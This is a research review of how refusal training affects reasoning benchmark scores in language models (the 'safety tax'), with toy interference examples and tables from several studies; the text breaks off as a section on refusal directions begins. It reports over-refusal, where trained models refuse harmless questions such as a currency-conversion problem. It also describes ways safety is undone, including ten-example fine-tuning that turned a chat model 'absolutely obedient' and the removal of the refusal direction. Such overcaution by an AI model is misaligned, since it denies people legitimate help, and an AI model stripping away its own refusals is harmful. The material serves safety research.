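# Do refusal training and general reasoning compete for the same internal representations?

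## What it means for refusal and reasoning to compete inside a model

Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. Developers usually apply it after the model has learned to solve problems in mathematics, science and programming, and the model is sometimes worse at them afterward. Researchers call this drop in reasoning scores the "safety tax". "Alignment tax" is an older and broader term.

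In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model (a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers), on 1,000 harmful requests. Each request was paired with the same short thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal. The share of harmful answers on a separate test fell from 60.4% to 0.8%. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, also fell, from 91.6% to 48.8%, although the training data had nothing to do with mathematics.

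Refusal training may lower reasoning scores because declining a request and working through a proof depend on the same internal mechanisms, so that no training could change one without affecting the other. It may also lower them because the training changed far more than refusal required. Huang and colleagues leaned towards the first explanation and described a seemingly "unavoidable" trade-off. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and includes the word "inevitably" in its definition of the safety tax. A later survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), argues from the evidence that safety and usefulness should be measured together, and warns against assuming that the loss has to happen. A fall in a benchmark score cannot show which explanation is right, because either could produce the same fall.

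### Weights, activations and gradients

A language model is a stack of layers. Its weights are numbers that training sets and that stay fixed during use, while its activations are numbers that the layers compute for each input. For every token (a word or part of a word), the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, typically several thousand numbers long. Each attention head and each block of neurons reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Refusals and algebra therefore pass through the same vector, even if they are otherwise separate.

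A representation is the pattern of activations a model uses to encode something about its input or its next output. Often this pattern is a direction, which is a fixed combination of activations that is large when some feature is present. The refusal direction is one example. Adding it to the activations makes the model refuse more, and removing it makes the model refuse less. A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions, and the term is used for both weights and activations.

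Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the wanted ones. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. A training step moves the weights a little way against the gradient:

θ ← θ − η·g

Here θ stands for the weights, g for the gradient and η for the step size.

The same arithmetic can be used to predict how refusal training affects reasoning. Suppose refusal training changes the weights by Δθ. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) approximates the resulting change in a reasoning loss by multiplying each entry of that loss's gradient by the matching entry of Δθ and adding up the results. If this sum, the inner product, is zero, the update doesn't change the reasoning loss "to first order", meaning for steps small enough that a straight-line approximation holds.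 A positive inner product indicates that the loss will rise and reasoning will get worse.

### How refusal training works and how researchers test reasoning

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on prompts with finished answers, raising the probability of each answer token by token. Preference training uses pairs of answers instead. Its common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a grader or a program scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often use these methods in sequence. The recipe in *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), for example, starts with supervised fine-tuning on reasoning about safety, then selects prompts of moderate difficulty, and finishes with reinforcement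 learning on rewards that a program can check.

Refusal training also needs example refusals. Huang and colleagues attached the same fixed thought to all of theirs, and other datasets use long thoughts copied from a larger model. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had the model write its own thoughts and refusals. They put an instruction before each harmful prompt, telling the model that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, and recorded the thought and refusal that followed. They also collected the model's ordinary answers to harmless prompts. They filtered both sets with a separate safety classifier, then trained the model on what remained. The harmless examples are meant to preserve general helpfulness. Without them, a model can easily start refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which is called over-refusal.

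These studies measure "general reasoning" with a small group of benchmarks. AIME24 has 30 problems from a mathematics contest, GSM8K has grade-school word problems, GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and HumanEval has short programming tasks. The score is the share of correct final answers or working programs. *SAVeR$^2$* defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's score after refusal training.

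That definition attributes the whole drop to refusal training but doesn't specify how the training caused it. Interfering gradients are only one possible cause. Sun and colleagues, whose method targets interference, also list the choice of data, a badly specified objective, poorly calibrated refusals, optimizer settings and the sensitivity of the benchmark. For example, a model that refuses a GPQA chemistry question because it sounds dangerous loses the point even though its knowledge of chemistry is unchanged.

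### Overlap in a small example

A model has more to represent than its residual stream has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as a network's representing more features than it has dimensions. A space has only as many perpendicular directions as dimensions, so some features must overlap, and reading one also picks up a little of the others it overlaps with. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) shows a small network that fits five features into a plane by arranging them as a pentagon. Interference stays low when features are sparse, because they are seldom active together. Features can also share dimensions because the things they stand for are related, as the days of the week are. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) calls this structural interference and distinguishes it from the incidental interference caused by lack of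 room. Refusal and reasoning could overlap for either reason.

A single linear unit with two weights can show how overlap between representations affects training. The unit's output is the inner product of its weights and its input, and a high output means "refuse". The input is (1, 0) for a reasoning prompt and (0.6, 0.8) for a harmful prompt. Both vectors have length 1, and their inner product, 0.6, measures how much they overlap. Refusal training has to raise the output on the harmful prompt by 1 and should leave the output on the reasoning prompt unchanged.

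Plain gradient training on the harmful prompt moves the weights in the direction of the harmful input, so the weight change here is (0.6, 0.8). The harmful output rises by 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, as intended. The reasoning output also rises, by 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, and this unintended change is the interference.

The change (0, 1.25) also raises the harmful output by 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, but it leaves the reasoning output unchanged. The unit learns the same refusal without the damage, though the change is a quarter longer. The interference was therefore avoidable, even though the two inputs overlap as much as before.

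In the final case, the harmful prompt reaches the unit as (1, 0), the same as the reasoning prompt. Refusal and reasoning compete here because every weight change moves both outputs by the same amount, so no change can raise one and leave the other alone.

Many cases fall between these. If the harmful input is roughly (0.99, 0.14), a harmless change still exists, but it is about (0, 7.1), seven times as long as the plain one. In a real network, a change of that size would probably disrupt something else. Crowding can rule out a harmless change entirely. If the original example gains a second reasoning prompt at (0, 1), the only weight change that leaves both reasoning prompts unaffected is zero.

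In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) derive the same rule for a small network that stores facts: a training step on a new fact moves the internal state of an old one in proportion to the inner product of their inputs. Similarity also matters when fine-tuning follows safety training. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning, even on harmless data, makes a model easier to jailbreak when that data resembles the safety data in the model's representations.

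*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) analyzes shifts in activations rather than in weights, and assumes that safety and each capability correspond to directions. It defines the tax rate as the squared length of the part of the safety direction that lies inside the capability subspace. With an overlap of 0.6, the rate is 0.36. A shift of length 1 can then increase safety by √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8 without reducing capability. This is also why the harmless weight change above had to have length 1/0.8 = 1.25.

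But the squared length discards the sign, which shows whether safety and capability rise together or one rises as the other falls. Young calls the trade-off unavoidable when the two directions coincide, yet in the equation for that case, safety and capability rise together. Complete overlap means that neither can change without the other. This is a problem only if the resulting change is harmful, as in the two-weight example, where the reasoning output was supposed to stay the same.

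The last case of the example may not apply to a whole model. Two prompts that give one unit identical inputs may still differ in an earlier layer, and training can change the layers in between so that the unit receives different inputs. Even if no harmless change exists at one place in the network, one may exist elsewhere.

### What could lie behind a lost score

Interference is avoidable when a refusal update damages reasoning but a different update could teach refusal equally well without that damage. If avoidable interference explains the safety tax, then models that refuse equally well should vary a lot in their reasoning scores, depending on the training data, the algorithm or which weights training can change.

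*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two wordings of the same refusal training data. Training the smaller s1.1-7B on the fixed-thought refusals of Huang and colleagues reduced its MATH500 accuracy from 81.4% to 10.2%. The researchers then asked the model to restate the same thoughts and refusals in its own words, and a fresh copy trained on the restated data scored 65.6%. That copy's average safety score was 96.3%, compared with 99.5% for the model trained on the original wording. This three-point difference in safety is a poor explanation for a 55-point difference in mathematics, so most of the original accuracy loss was avoidable.

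*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) gives general reasons to expect this. It uses a toy task with many equally correct solutions, in which a network shown an even digit may name any even digit, and likewise for odd ones. A small network was trained on this task and on recognizing clothes, and then on the digits alone. Networks that did equally well on digits forgot very different amounts about clothes. The amount depended closely on how far the network's output probabilities on the digit task had moved from where they started (a quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation, and 71% in a similar analysis of language models). Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than ordinary supervised fine-tuning because it tends to find solutions close to the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the starting model caused the least. None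 of these tasks involved refusal, but refusal is similar in that a model can decline a request in many acceptable ways.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple one-token classifier and finds that even correct training examples can cause forgetting, because training fits their style along with their content. A large set of refusals that all express the same idea contains a lot of style to fit.

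Competition is unavoidable if no update can teach a model the refusals without harming its reasoning. In that case, the harm should persist whatever data and training method are used, and it should grow as the model learns more of the refusals. A single method that teaches the refusals without harming reasoning would refute the claim for that model and those refusals, but no number of failed methods can prove it, because the next one might succeed.

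Young proposes a more constructive test, based on a theory that splits the tax into an irreducible part, set by how safety and capability are related in the data, and a packing part, which comes from superposition. The packing part shrinks as models get wider, provided the number of unrelated capabilities grows more slowly than the width. One could therefore plot the tax on each task against model width. If the tax keeps falling, that suggests packing is the cause, and if it levels off, that suggests a real conflict. In practice, larger models also differ in their data and training, which would make the curve harder to interpret.

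A score loss comes from a changed output habit when the model stops reasoning at length, though it still could. The fixed-thought refusals may have caused such a loss, because each one trains the model to think for a single sentence and then answer. A model that does the same on a contest problem will usually get it wrong. This loss is avoidable too, so a comparison of scores may not distinguish it from avoidable interference. Xie and colleagues' result is ambiguous for this reason, since rewording the refusals may have protected either the reasoning machinery or only the habit of using it. If only the habit changed, the model's chains of thought should be shorter after refusal training, and its score should recover quickly once something makes it reason at length again.

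Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, show how to test for a hidden ability. They taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To find out whether the facts were gone, they briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half, whose facts the retraining never mentioned. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, and it still reached 96% when they ran the same test at the end of training on the new people.

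The same pattern held for refusals. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient agent cut its safety score from 100% to 0%, and training it on ten refusals brought the score back to about 99%. For mathematics, the test needs a control, because retraining on worked solutions might teach the model something new. If retraining instead recovers a skill the model already had, the same brief training should do much less for a model that never had it.

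Palit and colleagues explain how knowledge in a shared representation can become inaccessible without being erased. In their experiments, the answers to the new facts all came from one part of the vocabulary, so training shifted the internal states for old and new facts in the same direction. The model could no longer retrieve the old facts, but their internal states still differed from one another. In a pretrained language model, removing one direction from each weight update restored the old facts. Training on refusals that all open with the same sentence could plausibly cause a similar shift, although the experiments tested only facts. If it does, refusal and reasoning share a representation, and the reasoning that training disrupts can still be recovered.

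Sharing representations with reasoning can also help refusal. A model sometimes has to infer that a request is harmful, for instance when the harmful aim is scattered through a long document. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Both refused every time when they only had to retrieve the harmful aim from the text, but less reliably when they had to assemble it from pieces. Refusing such requests requires reasoning, and some developers train models to reason about safety directly. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) examines one such method, deliberative alignment, in which a model learns this reasoning from a stronger model's examples.

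If refusal draws on reasoning in this way, then training on well-reasoned refusals should do little harm to reasoning scores and might even raise them, while damaging a model's reasoning should make it fail to refuse some of the harder requests it ought to refuse. A representation common to both tasks would also not be evidence of competition by itself.

It is less certain how much current models use their reasoning to refuse. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) finds that the chain of thought influences the outcome, since the choice between refusing and complying varies much less once the chain of thought is fixed. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) compared four open reasoning models with thinking on and off, and 70% to 97% of prompts got the same verdict either way. For those prompts at least, the model could reach its decision without visible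 reasoning, which leaves less room for reasoning skill to improve refusals.

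## Benchmark scores before and after refusal training

The simplest way to measure a safety tax is to test a model's reasoning, train the model to refuse, and test it again. The idea that alignment training can make a model less capable is older than reasoning models. Xie and colleagues credit the first study of this "alignment tax" to Askell and colleagues' 2021 paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. In 2025, Huang and colleagues studied the effect in reasoning models and introduced the narrower term "safety tax".

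### The Safety Tax experiment

Huang and colleagues divide building a safe reasoning model into two stages, reasoning training and then safety training. They downloaded models that had finished reasoning training and did the safety training themselves. Their main model, s1.1-32B, was built from Qwen-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. They trained all of s1.1-32B's weights for five epochs (passes through the data) on 1,000 harmful prompts, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵.

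The researchers trained one copy on the fixed-thought refusals and another on 1,000 examples from SafeChain, a dataset whose answers follow a long chain of thought about the request. They then gave each copy 1,000 new harmful prompts, and a moderation model counted the harmful answers. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
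| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after fixed-thought refusals | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |

Training on the fixed-thought refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers and halved the reasoning average. Training on SafeChain halved harmful answers and lowered the reasoning average by seven points. Some of these differences amount to very few problems. On AIME24, the drop from 40% to 30% after SafeChain training is a difference of three problems.

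Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison on two more 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, using only GPQA. Both scored about 15 points lower after training on the fixed-thought refusals. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B fell from 55.56% to 40.40%, while its share of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 6.3%. LIMO-32B fell from 49.49% to 34.85%, while its share of harmful answers fell from 29.5% to 1.2%.

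SafeChain had a less consistent effect. After training on it, the DeepSeek model answered two fewer of 198 questions correctly, and its share of harmful answers fell to 42.1%. LIMO's GPQA score fell by eight points, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, to 30.5%. It's hard to call LIMO's result a trade-off, because its reasoning score fell without any gain in safety. If refusal and reasoning competed for the same internal representations, a model that had learned no new refusals should not have become worse at reasoning.

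In 2026 Xie and colleagues, with Huang as a co-author, trained s1.1-32B on the fixed-thought refusals again. Its GPQA score fell from 60.1% to 35.4%, much as before. Its MATH500 score fell from 92.6% to 74.4%, a loss of 18 points compared with 43 in the original experiment. The smaller s1.1-7B did worse, with its average over four benchmarks falling from 57.8% to 18.5%. Its GPQA score of 25.8% is about what guessing among four options would give. The loss is repeatable, but its size can vary a lot even for one model and one dataset.

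### The dispute over SafeChain

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported in *SafeChain* that training on their safety dataset caused almost no loss in benchmark scores. To build the dataset, they started with 50,000 harmless and harmful prompts and had a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model answer each one five times. They kept a prompt only if a safety classifier passed all five answers, then picked one of the five at random, which left 40,000 examples. They trained two smaller models on these examples, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (R1-7B) and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (R1-8B), for two epochs at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵.

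After refusal training, R1-7B went from 83.4% to 83.6% on MATH500 and from 39.3% to 39.6% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Its share of safe answers on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, rose from 36.4% to 53.4%. R1-8B lost about three points on MATH500 but did not drop on LiveCodeBench, and its share of safe answers rose by about 16 points.

Jiang and colleagues also trained both models on the same 40,000 prompts with answers from GPT-3.5, which don't include a long chain of thought. R1-7B's share of safe answers rose to 95.2%, but its LiveCodeBench score fell to 14.5%. R1-8B's score fell from 40.4% to 17.4% on the same test and from 86.6% to 70.0% on MATH500. Both groups found that training on refusals without long reasoning substantially lowers benchmark scores, but they disagree about whether training on refusals with long reasoning lowers them at all.

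Huang and colleagues say that their result contradicts the earlier one, but the two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the discrepancy. Huang and colleagues used only harmful prompts from SafeChain, whereas 22,112 of the 40,000 examples in the full dataset are harmless. Those examples give the model practice at answering ordinary questions after long thought. The learning rate in the Safety Tax experiment was five times higher than in the earlier one. The SafeChain answers came from a DeepSeek model, so they probably resembled what R1-7B and R1-8B would have written. Huang and colleagues suggest this kind of similarity as a reason why their own DeepSeek model lost so little.

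A third group's results fall in between. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) trained R1-7B on SafeChain for one epoch at a low learning rate. Its average over four reasoning benchmarks fell from 54.5% to 52.7%, and its safety scores did not improve. Qwen3-8B's reasoning score fell by three points, and the model became less safe, with its score on the AttaQ safety benchmark falling from 0.73 to 0.49. In most studies, SafeChain seems to reduce reasoning scores slightly without reliably improving safety.

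The gains Jiang and colleagues report also call for caution. R1-7B rose from 39.0% to 63.4% on HumanEval after training on SafeChain, but it rose almost as far, to 62.2%, after training on the GPT-3.5 answers that sharply lowered its LiveCodeBench score. Both kinds of training more likely fixed a problem that had lowered the original HumanEval score, such as the form of the model's answers, than improved its programming skill.

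Scores for the same model before refusal training also differ between studies. Jiang and colleagues report that R1-8B solved 16.7% of AIME24. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2025) reports 39.2%, and *SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports 53.3%. Jiang and colleagues always took the model's most probable next token, while Zhang and colleagues averaged over four sampled answers per problem. These gaps are larger than most of the disputed drops in reasoning scores after refusal training, so scores are only worth comparing within one study.

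Noise can also make a tax appear where there is none. *SAVeR$^2$* counts any drop in reasoning as tax and any gain as zero tax, so the average tax over many models will be positive even if an update has no real effect and the scores vary only by chance.

### Lost ability or changed habit

After training on the fixed-thought refusals, s1.1-32B averaged 32.49%, about eight points below Qwen-32B-Instruct's 40.76%. If refusal training had only undone the reasoning training, the score should have fallen no further than about 40.76%. The update may have damaged skills the chat model already had, or it may have lowered the score by changing how much working the model writes out. Chat models usually write their working in the answer, so a model that skips the long thought without moving that working into the answer does less working than the chat model did.

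The best evidence on this comes from Jeung and colleagues, who trained R1-7B and R1-8B on the fixed-thought refusals and timed the models on reasoning benchmarks. The refusal-trained models finished much sooner than the originals, which suggests they produced less reasoning. Models trained on SafeChain took about as long as the originals.

The researchers also tested the original models, without changing their weights, by inserting an empty thinking block so that the models had to answer straight away. Jiang and colleagues call this method ZeroThink.

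| Model | Condition | MATH500 | GPQA | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | Original | 94.8 | 54.6 | 46.7 |
| R1-7B | Trained on fixed-thought refusals | 85.0 | 38.9 | 26.7 |
| R1-7B | Original with an empty thought | 81.2 | 37.4 | 23.2 |
| R1-8B | Original | 90.4 | 44.4 | 53.3 |
| R1-8B | Trained on fixed-thought refusals | 86.6 | 41.4 | 36.7 |
| R1-8B | Original with an empty thought | 86.2 | 45.5 | 40.0 |

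The refusal-trained models and the original models given an empty thought in place of reasoning score within about four points of each other on every test. Less thinking alone can therefore produce a loss of this size, without any damage to the weights. This doesn't prove that the trained models lost points because they thought less. They may have thought briefly instead of not at all, and similar averages could hide failures on different problems. Still, R1-7B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely changed after refusal training (52.5% to 52.7%), which is also consistent with the model thinking less rather than having damaged weights.

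Zhang and colleagues trained four models on refusals with empty thoughts, and two of them lost points on different kinds of benchmark. Qwen3-14B fell from 63.9% to 25.9% on LiveCodeBench but kept its 80.8% on AIME24. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B fell from 92.2% to 52.2% on MATH500 and from 71.7% to 52.5% on AIME24, while its LiveCodeBench score rose slightly. General damage to reasoning should hurt both contest mathematics and programming. It should also leave a model better at MATH500 than at the much harder AIME24, but the DeepSeek model's scores on the two were nearly equal after training. A model that skips its thinking only on some kinds of prompt could easily produce scores like these, though Zhang and colleagues did not test that explanation.

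Refusal training can also lower a benchmark score by making a model refuse harmless questions it is able to answer. Jeung and colleagues trained three copies of R1-8B to begin their thoughts about harmful prompts with a fixed phrase. The training differed only in the phrase. The copy that learned "Let's think about safety first" scored 84.0% on MATH500. The copy that learned to say it couldn't answer for safety reasons scored 75.8%, and the copy that learned to call the request harmful scored 47.6%. In one example, both lower-scoring copies used their phrase on a currency-conversion problem and refused to solve it. Xie and colleagues saw the same tendency in s1.1-7B. The original model answered all the harmless questions in XSTest, which are written to sound dangerous, but the model trained on refusals with a fixed thought answered only half of them.

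The amount of refusal training also affects scores. Xie and colleagues found that training s1.1-7B on ten fixed-thought refusals raised its average safety score from 38.3% to 89.3%. Training on a thousand raised it only about ten points further, to 99.5%. In a separate experiment, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as they trained on increasingly large subsets, starting with 100 examples. Much of this drop seems to have come from continuing to train the model after it had mostly learned to refuse.

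Jiang and colleagues' MoreThink method could show whether reasoning ability survives refusal training, though they used it to study safety. It deletes the marker that ends the model's thinking and can insert the word "Wait", which keeps the model thinking for up to 10,000 tokens. Huang and colleagues did not try this method or brief retraining on worked solutions, and they did not report average answer lengths. A changed habit is therefore a plausible but untested explanation for s1.1-32B's loss.

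### When reasoning training erodes refusal

The first two rows of the Safety Tax results show the opposite effect. Reasoning training raised the average score of Qwen-32B-Instruct from 40.76% to 63.40%, but its rate of harmful answers also rose, from 16.7% to 60.4%. Together with the safety tax, this can look as if refusal and reasoning compete for one limited resource.

Some of the evidence for this erosion compares reasoning models with the wrong starting models. Huang and colleagues use Qwen-32B-Instruct as the starting point for the DeepSeek model, but Jiang and colleagues list its parent as plain Qwen2.5-32B, which is not the chat version. Jia and colleagues report that R1-7B scores 0.35 for safety on prompts about deception, against 0.91 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but R1-7B's parent is a mathematics model. So neither reasoning model necessarily had strong refusals to lose.

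A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model allows a fairer comparison, because its developers built it from the chat model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the two models' answers to 350 prompts. GPT-4o rated the chat model's answer safer in 45.7% of cases and the reasoning model's safer in 32.3%. Safety still declined, but much less than in s1.1-32B.

In a more recent study, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-3B. A judge rated 15.4% of its responses unsafe, compared with 10.5% for Qwen2.5-3B. The researchers also tested OLMo 3, whose developers published checkpoints from each training stage. On a benchmark of harmful requests, 39.0% of the base model's answers were unsafe. That fell to 3.9% at the end of the ordinary chat branch and 7.6%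 at the end of the reasoning branch. Both branches became far safer than the base model, but the reasoning branch improved less. The branches also differed in their data and objectives, so the gap may not be due to reasoning training alone.

Users can switch Qwen3's thinking on and off without changing its weights. Latif and colleagues found that turning thinking on raised the share of unsafe final answers at all four model sizes they tested. The increase was largest for the 1.7-billion-parameter model (31.7% to 40.8%) and smallest for the 8-billion-parameter one (18.3% to 20.0%, which could be chance). Jia and colleagues also found Qwen3-8B less safe with thinking on. Because the weights are the same in both modes, the model still has whatever it needs to refuse when thinking is on, and the thinking itself leads it to comply.

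When Jiang and colleagues gave R1-7B an empty thought, the share of its StrongReject responses that were safe rose from 36.4% to 99.7%. Part of that increase came simply from removing the thoughts, which could themselves be harmful. But most of the final answers must also have improved. Reasoning training had left the model's ability to refuse largely intact but changed when the model used it. Refusal training may affect reasoning in the same way.

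Strong reasoning and reliable refusal can exist in the same model. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares 32 models, and the three safest are all reasoning models: two sizes of GPT-OSS and a thinking version of Qwen3-Next. The paper also warns that post-training and distillation can weaken safety. Its comparison can't show why some models are safer than others, because models from different developers differ in too many ways.

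### Refusal training with little or no tax

Several groups have trained reasoning models to refuse with almost no drop in their benchmark scores. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 1,000 safe responses to harmful prompts and 100 answers to harmless ones. In one version, GPT-4o wrote a short thought before each refusal. They also tested published models trained on STAR-1, which has 1,000 examples with long thoughts that cite safety policies, and RealSafe-R1, which has 15,000 examples with thoughts from DeepSeek-R1. In the table, attack success is the share of harmful prompts, both plain and disguised, that get an unsafe answer.

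| Model | Refusal training | Reasoning average | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | None | 58.4 | 63.3 | 0.8 |
| R1-7B | Short thoughts | 59.7 | 7.3 | 12.0 |
| R1-7B | STAR-1 | 58.9 | 18.7 | 34.0 |
| R1-7B | RealSafe-R1 | 58.3 | 3.3 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek 32B | None | 73.5 | 52.0 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek 32B | Short thoughts | 75.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek 32B | STAR-1 | 70.6 | 19.3 | 12.4 |
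| DeepSeek 32B | RealSafe-R1 | 72.3 | 5.3 | 16.0 |

Short thoughts made two of the four models much safer without lowering their reasoning averages. In the other two, the reasoning average fell, by about four points for R1-8B and three for Qwen3-14B. The more visible side effect in R1-7B was over-refusal, which mathematics tests would mostly not detect. When Zhang and colleagues left out the harmless examples, over-refusal in R1-7B rose as high as 54.7%.

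Short thoughts are therefore not harmful in themselves. The fixed-thought refusals are also short, but they repeat the same sentence for every request, whereas GPT-4o's thoughts explain what is wrong with each one. Zhang and colleagues also used a lower learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is a tenth of the rate in the Safety Tax experiment. When they raised it, reasoning fell markedly and the models became less safe. Because the higher rate made both worse, it was a bad setting, and the reasoning lost to it was avoidable interference.

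Training on STAR-1 lowered reasoning scores in one study but not in another. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on it at the higher learning rate, and the reasoning average fell from 57.8% to 40.7%. Jia and colleagues trained R1-7B on it at the lower rate, and the average stayed at 54.5%. The learning rate may explain the difference, but so may the model, since DeepSeek-R1 generated the reasoning in STAR-1 and R1-7B had already learned from DeepSeek-R1.

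Jia and colleagues then compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same STAR-1 prompts. For reinforcement learning, they used a separate reward model to score responses and a penalty to discourage the trained model from drifting far from its starting point. Reinforcement learning raised R1-7B's reasoning average from 54.5% to 55.9% and its score on AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses risky requests, from 0.26 to 0.66. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the AIR-Bench score to 0.59. Qwen3-8B showed a similar pattern, although it lost about a point on GPQA.

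In this study, the choice of supervised data mattered more than the choice between supervised and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on STAR-1 did not lower either model's average score, but fine-tuning on other datasets did. Training Qwen3-8B on R2D-R1 cut its average from 67.7% to 59.9% and barely improved its safety. The researchers' conclusion that reinforcement learning preserves reasoning better is therefore stronger than their results support.

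Jia and colleagues also measured entropy at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where a chain of thought often changes course, to see whether training changed how the models reason. Entropy is higher when probability is spread more evenly across possible next tokens. On AIME24 problems, it averaged 3.12 for the original R1-7B, 3.00 after reinforcement learning and 2.73 after supervised fine-tuning. Jia and colleagues link the lower value to weaker reasoning, since a model that favors one next step too strongly explores fewer alternatives. But the fine-tuned model scored 46.88% on AIME24, slightly above the original's 46.30%.

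Reinforcement learning can also lower reasoning scores. When Latif and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 88.0%, while the share of unsafe responses hardly changed (15.4% to 15.2%). A method that doesn't use gradients worked better. It adds random noise to the weights to make 30 variants, scores their answers, and moves the weights toward the better variants, while constantly pulling them back toward the starting weights. This reduced unsafe responses to 9.9%, about the level of the parent model, and the model solved one fewer mathematics problem than before training. Without the pull, it solved three fewer, and the drop in unsafe responses was too small to distinguish from chance.

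That fits the idea that refusal training does less harm when it keeps the model close to the original. But this can't fully explain the difference, because the GRPO run also penalized drift. It also used different prompts and a different amount of sampling, and each method had only one run, so the comparison is weak evidence about which algorithm is better.

The smallest intervention is SAFEPATH, from Jeung and colleagues, which trains a model to begin its reasoning about harmful prompts with "Let's think about safety first" and leaves the rest of the reasoning untrained. After only 100 training steps, R1-7B's harmful answers on StrongReject fell from 49.2% to 10.4%. Its AIME24 score stayed at 46.7%, and it lost less than half a point on MATH500 and about four points on GPQA. R1-8B's harmful answers fell from 37.3% to zero, but it lost more on MATH500, dropping from 90.4% to 84.0%.

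The phrase also works without any training. When Jeung and colleagues inserted it at the start of every thought, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's average reasoning score went from 75.6% to 76.1%, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 32.9% to 13.3%. The same weights could therefore refuse more and reason equally well. But 13.3% is still far above the near-zero rates of the fixed-thought refusals, and getting the model to refuse the remaining harmful requests might reduce its reasoning scores.

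### Filters in commercial models

Commercial models combine strong reasoning with low rates of harmful answers, but it's hard to tell how much refusal training contributes to those low rates. Many companies also use external filters, separate programs that can block a prompt or an answer. Jiang and colleagues warn that such filters may have inflated the safety scores of the two commercial models they tested, Gemini-Thinking and Kimi k1.5. Filters block answers without changing the model's weights, so they can't compete with reasoning for the model's representations.

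A fair test would need scores for one model before and after refusal training, with the filters off. Developers who train for several goals at once may not have both sets of scores. Huang and colleagues quote DeepSeek's description of R1's final training stage, which aims to make the model more helpful and harmless while "simultaneously refining its reasoning capabilities". Scores from before and after that stage would combine the effects of training for helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning.

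### Why equal scores can have different causes

After training on refusals with a fixed thought, R1-7B scored nearly the same as it did when given an empty thought with no change to its weights. The scores would also be similar if training had damaged the model's ability to do algebra by about the same amount.

Unchanged scores are ambiguous too. Qwen3-8B scored 96.40% on MATH500 both before and after reinforcement learning, so it was already answering almost every question correctly. Training could have disturbed the representations it uses for mathematics without changing enough answers to affect the score.

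## Refusal directions in chat models and what removing them costs

Researchers can change a model's activations while it runs and measure the effects on refusal and reasoning. If reasoning relies on the representation that produces refusals, removing that representation should lower reasoning scores.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) introduced the usual form of this test, using chat models, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Most later studies of refusal inside a model use or revise their method.

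### Finding and testing a direction

The method needs a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. The researchers run the model on every prompt and record the residual stream at one layer and one token, usually near the end of the prompt. They average the recordings within each set and take the difference:

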